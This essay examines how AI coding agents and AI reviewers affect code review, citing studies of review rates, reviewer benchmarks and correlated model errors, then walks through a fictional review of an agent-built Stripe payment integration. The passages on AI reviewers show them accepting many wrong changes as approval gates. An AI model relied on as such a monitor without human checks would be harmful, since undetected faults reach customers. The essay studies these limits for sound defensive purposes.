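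It reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. AI didn't cause all of that increase, because output was also rising across the company for other reasons. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, and they consider even this uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

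The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
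| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Although the percentage of pull requests with a human review fell, people were reviewing more than twice as many by the end as before the mandate. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, about 89 had a human review and 11 had none. By the end, there were 310 for every 100 before, of which about 211 had a human review and 99 had none, so the number that nobody reviewed had grown about ninefold.

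Most of the extra human work was approval without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. The data don't show how carefully reviewers read changes before approving them without comment, but a reviewer with twice the load and the same working day probably reads each change less closely.

Review also became slower. After the mandate, pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. He and colleagues also tracked the slowest tenth of merged pull requests. Among those that received written comments from a person, the time from first commit to merge began at about 63 hours, peaked near 114 and was still about 73 in 2026. The figure for all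 pull requests recovered only because more of them were merged without waiting for human review.

The shift also appears outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* examined open-source projects run by AI developers and other large organisations. It found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and that the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for most of it.

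### Why a flat revert rate proves little

The company's merge rate, the share of pull requests it accepted, changed little. He and colleagues call it essentially flat, although a footnote gives a fall from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is also a poor measure of quality here, because the company had changed who approves pull requests. If reviewers have less time and a program approves some changes automatically, a worse pull request can have the same chance of acceptance as a better one had before.

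The revert rate looks more useful. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble. If weaker review had let through much more bad code, reverts should have made up a larger share of all pull requests, but their share fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

An unchanged revert rate doesn't prove that quality stayed the same. A team reverts a change only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of writing a fix. When the dental practice's appointments shifted by an hour, every request returned a success code and nobody noticed for months. By then, other code might have depended on the faulty change, and a developer would probably have corrected it with a new pull request, which doesn't count as a revert.

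He and colleagues estimate that, with AI use at its April 2026 level, developers produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They also found that developers weren't disproportionately likely to submit a fix within two weeks of merging their AI-written code, but this test would miss fixes made by a colleague or after the two weeks.

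A steady fault rate can also mean more trouble for customers. If one change in 100 causes a fault and a company goes from 1,000 changes a month to 3,100, its customers encounter 31 faults a month instead of 10.

### What AI reviewers find

At this company, AI tools took over much of the reviewing, so their quality matters a lot. The most favourable evidence comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, in which Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CRBugBench from the histories of 98 open-source projects. For each of 1,000 known bugs, they found the pull request that introduced it and had an agent review the request without telling the agent that it contained a bug. Reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before merging and missed the rest.

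Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. Each Opus 5 review cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those that people had missed in the project's own review.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. They add the bugs the agent found to the ones people had already caught, and assume that people would act on every correct comment and remain as careful as before. The estimate may be optimistic. They cite an earlier experiment in which expert developers who received model-written reviews found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

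The agents' weaknesses matter for integrations. They were much better at finding bugs visible in the changed lines than bugs that required knowledge of other files, the project or how it behaved when running. In two large private codebases at one company, where fewer than a quarter of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, performance dropped by as much as 25.5%. The agents also did worse on large changes and on bug fixes, perhaps because they focused on whether the fix worked and overlooked what else it changed. They seldom ran the code, and some trusted misleading comments or misjudged how an outside library behaved.

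Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report far lower scores in *CR-Bench-v2*, where the best systems they tested found about a third of known defects. They used older models, and their simplest set-up sent the model only the changed lines in a single request, so their results don't contradict the higher figure for Opus 5. They also found that 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial review tool from Google, were useful, but that it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged the tool by whether its comments were sensible would be pleased with it and have little idea how many defects it missed.

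### Using a model as the gate

A team that lets a model approve changes also needs to know how often the model approves bad code and rejects good code. Shen and colleagues tested this with 90 agent-written changes to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the original benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. Three Claude models reviewed each change at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before it answers. The table shows results for the strongest model and the cheapest.

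| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, of 55 | Correct changes rejected, of 35 | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low effort | 37 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 26 | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high effort | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Haiku 5.5, low effort | 43 | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, high effort | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |

More effort helped, but reviewers still accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes at every setting. These were deliberately hard cases, since an obviously broken change would have failed the original tests. Some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes may also have been correct decisions, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the problem description may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Two of the three researchers work on Trust My Bot, a harness that sends every change through an AI reviewer, so they had no incentive to find this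 result.

Even the low false-alarm rate in the table leads to many mistaken rejections when most of the incoming code is good. Suppose 1,000 changes pass their tests and 167 of them are wrong, the rate Shen and colleagues use for Django. At medium effort, Opus would stop about 88 of the wrong changes and let 79 through. It would also reject about 48 of the 833 good ones, so roughly a third of its rejections would be mistakes. This estimate is based on only two false alarms in 35, so the real proportion could be quite different.

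Adding reviewers doesn't always get rid of false alarms. In *Refute-or-Promote (2026)*, more than 80 agents, including some told to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single test showed that the flaw didn't exist. Poor reports also take up reviewers' attention instead of saving it. According to the same paper, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, permanently ended their rewards for reporting flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of genuine reports below 5%.

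### Does a related model make the same mistakes?

If Claude writes an integration and Claude reviews it, the reviewer may miss whatever the author missed. *When Does a Second Model Help? (2026)* cites a study of more than 350 language models that gives this worry some support. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. But most of those tests were multiple-choice, and two models can more easily pick the same wrong option than make the same mistake in a program.

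A second review by the same model can also add findings. *When Does a Second Model Help?* measured the overlap between two sets of review findings and reported 52.2% when both sets came from the same model, so many findings appeared in only one set. A second review may be worth paying for even without a second supplier, though some of the extra findings will be false alarms.

A model's bias towards its own code seems to be a smaller problem. In *Style, Not Self (2026)*, models chose between two solutions to short programming problems without knowing who had written them. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's solutions to those problems 63.4% and 64.2% of the time. Much of the remaining gap came from Claude's preference for documented code. When only one solution had a description at the top, Claude chose that one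 84% of the time. After the researchers removed such style differences, Claude no longer favoured its own code.

A reviewer model from another company is a sensible precaution, but it can't correct errors in the documentation that both models rely on. If the documentation is misleading, as in the example of Sam's login token, any model or person relying on it could approve a faulty integration.

### Choosing what people read

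StrongDM responded to the shortage of reviewers by no longer reviewing code. A less drastic option is to focus human review on the changes where it matters most. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests can be merged without human review, and to track the code that nobody reads. Yang et al. recommend matching review effort to the complexity of the change. Pereira et al., whose reviewers missed two thirds of the defects, think AI should help human reviewers but shouldn't decide what gets merged.

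The main argument for having people review only the riskiest changes and a random sample of the rest is that they get more time for each risky change. Suppose a team receives 300 changes a month and its reviewers have 50 hours. If they review everything, each change gets ten minutes. That may be enough for a new button label, but not for the code that decides who can see patients' records. Suppose the team instead judges that 60 of the changes could cause serious harm. People review those and a random 24 of the other 240, and AI tools review the rest. At ten minutes each, the random sample takes four hours, which leaves 46 minutes for each of the 60.

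In CRBugBench, human reviewers were better than agents at catching problems that would make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs. Results from the private codebases suggest that agents struggle most when the answer depends on knowledge of the business or its other systems that isn't in the code. For example, someone who works at the dental practice may know that a full copy sends everyone a text message.

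One risk of selecting changes for review is choosing the wrong ones. The size of a change is a poor guide by itself, because replacing `calendars.read` with `calendars.write` alters one word and lets an integration delete appointments. The agent's description of a change isn't reliable either. In CRBugBench, misleading descriptions misled the agents that trusted them. It's safer to select by facts that an ordinary program can check, such as whether a change touches login code, requests a new permission or calls an endpoint that moves money.

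The random sample is meant to catch errors in the selection, but it does so slowly. If the reviewers find nothing wrong in 24 changes, as many as 12% of the routine changes could still be faulty (at 95% confidence). After a year of clean samples, or 288 changes, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

Review also spreads knowledge through a team, so someone who has skipped reviewing routine changes for six months will understand less of the code around the risky ones. The sample helps a little with this too, and a team could rotate the routine reviews so that at least one person has recently read each part of the program.

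Extra review time doesn't guarantee a better result either. Any sensible rule for choosing which code to review more closely would have selected Cloudflare's login library, but its reviewers still missed the problem with the return address. They might have done better by checking the standard's requirements one at a time, finding the line of code that enforces each one and sending a request that the server should refuse.

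## Reviewing a payment integration before release: a worked example

A fictional company posts replacement toothbrush heads to subscribers and takes 10,000 card payments a month, averaging $18 each. A coding agent has written its new payment integration from Stripe's documentation, working in a sandbox. The integration has four jobs. Every night it charges the customers whose orders are due. It receives webhook events from Stripe and marks orders as paid in the sales database, which the warehouse uses to decide what to post. Each morning it compares the previous day's payments with the database. It also deletes customers from the database once they no longer appear in Stripe's list.

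All the agent's tests pass, including 20 charges in the sandbox. Nadia, a developer who didn't work on the integration, has to decide whether it can go live. The faults she finds are invented too, but real documentation warns against most of them.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) also requires companies to check custom software for security faults before releasing it (Requirement 6.2.3, reproduced in WithPCI's *Bespoke and custom software is reviewed prior to being released into production*). If a company reviews the code manually, the reviewers must be people other than the author who know secure coding, and management must approve the change (the next clause, reproduced in WithPCI's *If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*). How much of the standard applies to a company depends on how it handles card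 data.

The word "if" implies that a company can use other methods of review. When an agent writes code at a developer's request, it isn't obvious which of them is the author, so the cautious reading is that neither counts as an independent reviewer. The requirement concerns security, so an integration could satisfy it and still charge people twice.

### What the money should do

Nadia talks to the sales manager before reading the code. David Benchi, a technical adviser who reviews large customers' integrations, recommends this order in an article for Stripe. He spends the first fifteen minutes asking what should and must never happen to the money, because reading the code first biases him.

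The sales manager says the company has promised never to take money for something it can't send. But the agent's code charges every order at midnight on its due date, before anybody has checked the stock. Stripe's API allows either policy. If the integration sets `capture_method: "manual"`, it can reserve the money on the customer's card and collect it only after the warehouse confirms the order.

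The documentation explains what this setting does, but whether to use it depends on what the business has promised its customers. The agent's tests don't settle that either, because they only confirm that the charge goes through at midnight, which is how the agent interpreted the task.

Benchi describes five faults of this kind. In each, the code ran without an error.

| What the company sees | What the code does |
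|---|---|
| Banks seem to approve only 43% of payments, when the true rate is above 90% | Resubmits payments that can't succeed on a second attempt, such as those on expired cards |
| Payments wait indefinitely for the customer to confirm their identity | Never shows the customer the confirmation step |
| A customer's money is on hold, but there is no order | Creates the order from the customer's browser after the hold, so closing the tab loses it |
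| A seller on the company's platform can no longer take real payments | Ignores notices that the seller's account needs attention |
| The company refunds payments it had earned | Treats payment methods that take a day or two to complete like cards |

The first fault could produce such a low figure. In a hypothetical case where 92 of 100 customers pay at the first attempt and the code makes 15 failed attempts for each of the other eight, there are 92 approvals in 212 attempts, or 43%. A manager who saw only that percentage might blame the bank or the payment company.

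Benchi's list is a good guide to what a reviewer should look for, but he doesn't say how often these faults occur or compare agents' integrations with people's. His customers also come to him because something has gone wrong, so his cases can't be used to estimate an error rate.

He suggests turning each business decision into a rule that a program, or a second agent, checks on every build. One example rule requires every held payment to carry an order number. This is useful, but code that attaches a cancelled order's number would still pass. Another rule checks that the integration subscribes to events about slow payments, but not whether it handles them correctly.

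Nadia therefore tests the effect of the manager's rule. Her test marks an item as out of stock, runs the nightly job and checks that nobody has paid for the item. The agent's version fails. Only a person could have supplied the rule, but the test can now enforce it automatically on every later version.

### One charge or two

The charging code waits 30 seconds for a reply from Stripe and tries again if none arrives. If Stripe charged the card but the reply got lost, the customer pays twice. Square, another payment company, uses the same example in its documentation.

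Suppose 0.5% of charges time out after they have succeeded. In a month of 10,000 charges, 50 customers would pay twice, and the refunds would total $900. The agent's 20 sandbox charges would probably not reveal the problem, because the chance of seeing no timeout in 20 calls is 0.995^20, or about 90%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would require about 600 calls, if the sandbox timed out as often as the live service.

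The remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the integration sends with the request. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that Stripe saves its first reply under this key. If a second request arrives with the same key, Stripe returns the saved reply and doesn't charge the card again. If the amount has changed, Stripe returns an error instead.

Nadia searches the code and finds an idempotency key on every charge. But the agent's code generates the key inside the retry loop, so each attempt gets a new key and Stripe treats each attempt as a separate charge. An automated check that looked only for the presence of a key would have passed this code. The integration should create the key once and save it in the database before the first attempt. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* recommends saving the key whenever an application might retry after a restart. Stripe's libraries can generate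 keys for their own automatic retries, but those keys don't prevent a duplicate charge when a job crashes and starts again.

If the integration used the customer number as the idempotency key, someone who placed two $18 orders on the same day would pay for only one, because Stripe would answer the second request with its reply to the first. The order number is better, but Stripe can save refusals as well as successes. If a bank declined a card and the customer asked the company to try again an hour later, the same key would return the same refusal. Nadia therefore uses the order number plus an attempt number, such as `order-4817-1`. The integration increases the attempt number only after confirming that the previous attempt failed.

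Stripe guarantees to keep an idempotency key for only 24 hours. If the nightly job crashes on Friday and somebody restarts it on Monday, Stripe may have deleted Friday's keys and could charge the same cards again. After 24 hours, the integration has to look up what happened to the payment before retrying it.

A 500 reply also needs more care than it did with the calendar, where the code could wait and retry. Stripe warns that the charge may have gone through despite the error. Retrying with the old key will return the same 500, and retrying with a new key might cause a second charge. These rules apply to version 1 of Stripe's API. Version 2 has a 30-day window and treats repeated requests differently, so an agent that combined pages about both versions could easily write the wrong rule.

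To test all this without waiting for a real timeout, Nadia puts a small program between the integration and the sandbox. The program passes the charge on to Stripe, discards the reply, and counts the payments in the test account after the integration has retried. It finds two payments with the agent's code and one with the corrected code. She then repeats the test with a restart between the attempts. People still have to deal with any payment whose outcome remains unclear after the lookup, and Stripe advises contacting its support staff before repeating such a payment.

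### Forged, repeated and out-of-order notifications

The integration receives webhook events at a public web address, so anyone who finds the address can send it a message. If someone sent a forged notice of a successful payment, the warehouse would post a parcel that nobody had paid for.

Stripe prevents this by signing its messages. It computes a signature from the time and text of the message and a secret that it shares with the company. The integration repeats the calculation and compares the results. Somebody without the secret can't produce a matching signature. By default, Stripe's libraries also reject messages more than five minutes old, so that an attacker can't copy a genuine one and send it again later. Setting this limit to zero turns the age check off instead of making it stricter.

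The agent based its code on the first Ruby example in Stripe's webhook guide. When a signature is wrong, that example prints a warning and sets the response status to 400. But it has no `return` after that, so the program goes on to handle the event and changes the status to 200. This is harmless in the example, where the handling code is only comments, but the toothbrush company's version marks an order as paid at that point. A later example on the same page includes the `return`.

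A reader could easily miss this, as Cloudflare's reviewers missed the absent check in their login library. Nadia sends a forged message and checks the database to see whether the order has changed. She doesn't rely on the status code alone, because an agent in Liang and Ho's benchmark mistook an error for success. She also runs the test with the secret missing from the settings, because the example skips the signature check when it has no secret.

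Genuine messages can also cause errors, because Stripe occasionally delivers an event twice and the agent's code would order a second parcel. The usual protection is to keep a list of the event identifiers that the integration has already processed. But Stripe sometimes creates two events with different identifiers for the same occurrence, so the integration also has to compare the type of event and the payment it refers to. Nadia's test sends both kinds of duplicate and checks that the warehouse has only one parcel to post.

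Stripe asks for a quick reply before any slow work begins. The agent followed this advice by replying first and updating the database afterwards. If the server crashes between the two, Stripe has already received a success code and won't automatically send the event again, so the order stays marked as unpaid in the database. The integration should save the event, reply, and then do the slow work from the saved copy.

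Events can also arrive in any order. A new subscription may produce four: one for the subscription, two for the invoice and one for the charge. These can arrive in 24 orders, and the agent may have seen only one or two of them in the sandbox. A program can send the events in all 24 orders and check that the database ends up the same each time. It is safer for the integration to fetch the subscription's current state from Stripe than to rely on the order of events. Sorting them by time wouldn't solve the problem, because some of Stripe's timestamps are accurate only to the second.

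Some events may never arrive. Stripe keeps trying to deliver a live event for up to three days, so a server that is down over a four-day holiday could miss some. In a sandbox, it retries only three times over a few hours. According to Stripe's *Go-live checklist*, the live account also needs its own webhook address. If nobody registers one, every sandbox test will still pass, but the company will charge customers and not send their parcels.

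### Ten payments out of 333

The morning comparison should catch a double charge or a missing notification. It gets the previous day's payments from Stripe, which returns long lists in pages. According to Stripe's *How pagination works*, a page contains up to ten results by default, with the newest first, and a field called `has_more` shows whether more results remain.

The agent's code reads only the first page of payments. The test account's six payments all fit on that page, but the live account will have about 333 a day. The comparison would examine ten of them, or 3%, report that everything matched, and miss most of the double charges it was supposed to find. Every developer agent in *τ^τ-Bench* overlooked split results in much the same way.

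To test this without creating hundreds of payments, Nadia sets the page size to one, creates three payments and checks that the comparison includes all three. A program can repeat the test on every build.

The same function supplies the customer list for the clean-up job, where the fault is much more serious. The company has 9,000 customers. On its first night, the job would receive only the ten newest, treat the other 8,990 as former customers, and delete them from the sales database. The fault didn't show in the sandbox, which had only five customers, and the job correctly deleted the one who had closed an account.

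Reading every page fixes this fault, but the list could also be short because a request failed halfway or somebody left the sandbox key in the live settings. Nadia wants the job to be safe even when the list is wrong, so her version marks customers as closed and deletes them 30 days later. It stops if it is about to mark more than 20 in one night, and it shows a person the names before the final deletion. The company also has to decide which records to keep for its accounts and which to erase when a customer asks, since Stripe's documentation can't determine this.

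Stripe describes its version 1 DELETE requests as idempotent, but the first one may still be impossible to undo.

### Permissions, keys and logs

The agent's code uses the company's secret key. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* warns that any person or program with this key can issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts. Stripe recommends a restricted key instead, especially for AI agents. For each kind of object, the company gives the restricted key read access, write access or neither.

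A program can work out most of the permission list from Stripe's record of the requests the integration made in the sandbox. This integration needs to create payments and read customers. But the record omits anything the tests didn't exercise, such as a job that runs once a quarter. It also includes every request the code made, so an unnecessary refund function would make refund permission look like something the key needs. A person should therefore approve the final list. Stripe already requires a person at this step, because creating a key in its dashboard involves two-factor verification.

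Even a restricted key can be too broad. Write permission covers creating, changing and deleting records, so a key that can correct a customer's address can also delete the customer's record. This integration only needs read access to customers. Nadia limits its access to the sales database in the same way.

She next looks for keys stored where they shouldn't be. Stripe's keys begin with recognisable prefixes, such as `sk_live_` for a live secret key and `whsec_` for a webhook secret, so a program can search for them. The search finds no keys in the current code, but it finds a live one in the Git history. A developer had pasted it into a settings file, and although the agent later removed it, anyone with a copy of the repository can still recover it. Stripe's *Best practices for managing secret API keys* advises against storing keys even in a private repository and says to replace an exposed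 key immediately. Stripe's *Protecting against compromised API keys* adds that if the replacement may have leaked in the same way, the company should fix the cause and replace the key again.

The logs need a similar search, because the agent's code logs the whole request whenever a charge fails, including the customer's name and email address. A program can find this by running the tests with an invented customer's details and searching the logs for them. A person then has to decide what the support team needs to see. An order number and the error would probably be enough.

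### What the agent could reach while building

The agent worked in a sandbox, so none of its mistakes reached a customer. Stripe's older test mode gives less protection because it shares settings with the live account, according to Stripe's *Testing use cases*. An agent that changed a shared setting there could also change it for real customers. Sandboxes keep their settings separate from the live account's. Stripe's *Sandboxes* also recommends using different sandboxes for development and automated tests.

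According to Stripe's *Sandbox settings*, Stripe copies the live account's settings when somebody creates the sandbox, but it doesn't update the copy afterwards. If the company has since changed its live settings, the tests may be using outdated ones. A program can list the differences if it can access the settings, but a person has to say which ones are intentional.

An agent building an integration should also have no access to live data, because a key restricted to the sandbox is enough for that work. Stripe advertises tools that give an agent "live account data", which could be a great help in diagnosing a fault.

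The agent's copy of the sales database should contain invented customers. According to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.5*, the card industry's standard bans real card numbers from test systems unless the company protects those systems as strictly as its live ones. The rule covers only card numbers, but names and addresses deserve the same caution. Related requirements listed at myctrl.tools include access controls between test and live systems, and separate roles so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. At Nadia's company, the agent therefore shouldn't be able to release its own work.

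Invented test data should still resemble real data. If the sandbox had contained several hundred customers, the agent's own tests might have exposed the paging fault.

### Releasing it to a few customers first

A sandbox moves no real money, so the first live payments are also a test. Adyen, another payment company, tells customers in its *Go live checklist* to make real payments once they have configured their live account. Nadia begins with five staff members, who each buy a pack and receive a refund. This shows that the live key works, the live webhook address receives events and the warehouse gets the orders.

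The integration then handles 1% of charges, then 10%, then all of them. Larger stages are more likely to expose rare faults. If the retry fault had survived the review, a stage of 100 charges would have had about a 39% chance of including a timeout. A stage of 1,000 would have had a 99% chance, and the company would have had about five double charges to refund instead of 50.

This works only if a person or a program is looking for the fault. A program checks every hour that no order has two payments and that every payment has an order. The sales manager reads the complaints and looks at a few orders by hand. A charge on the wrong day would pass the program's checks, but a customer might well complain about it.

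Nadia also needs to be able to return to the old integration, so it stays installed and one setting switches customers to it. She tests the setting in the sandbox by changing it halfway through a nightly run. The old code charges several customers again because it skips only orders marked as paid, and the notifications for the latest payments haven't arrived yet. Both versions need to mark an order as "charging" before they send the payment request. If an order already has that mark, they need to look up the earlier attempt before charging it.

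Stripe can keep an old key working for up to seven days after its replacement, which would normally give the company a week to switch back to the old integration. But this old key is in the Git history, so Nadia has to replace it immediately and give the old integration a new key before the release starts.

Switching back to the old code doesn't return money or recover deleted records. Nadia therefore has the new integration label every payment it makes, so that the company can find and refund it if necessary, and she backs up the database before each stage.

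The table ranks her checks by how much harm an error would do and how hard it would be to undo. The order is a judgement and would differ for another business. Paging comes last because a faulty comparison is easy to rerun, although the same fault in the clean-up job caused the error at the top of the table.

| Check | If it is wrong | Can the company undo it? | Who does the check |
|---|---|---|---|
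| Deletions | 8,990 customer records disappear | Only from a backup, without later changes | A program lists them; a person approves |
| Keys in code or logs | A thief can read customer data and move money | A new key stops further use, but money and data may be gone | A program searches; a person replaces the key |
| Permissions | A bug or theft can affect the whole account | They are easy to narrow, but damage may be permanent | A program lists what the code uses; a person approves |
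| Forged notifications | The warehouse posts parcels that nobody paid for | Rarely, once a parcel has gone | A program |
| When to charge | Customers pay for goods the company can't send | Yes, with refunds, though some customers may leave | A person decides; a program enforces it |
| Retries | 50 customers a month pay twice | Yes, with refunds | A program; a person handles unclear outcomes |
| Repeated notifications | Some customers get two parcels | Partly, if they return one | A program |
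| Notifications out of order | The database shows the wrong status | Usually, by asking Stripe for the current one | A program |
| Paging in the morning comparison | Other faults go unnoticed | Yes, by running it again on the full list | A program |
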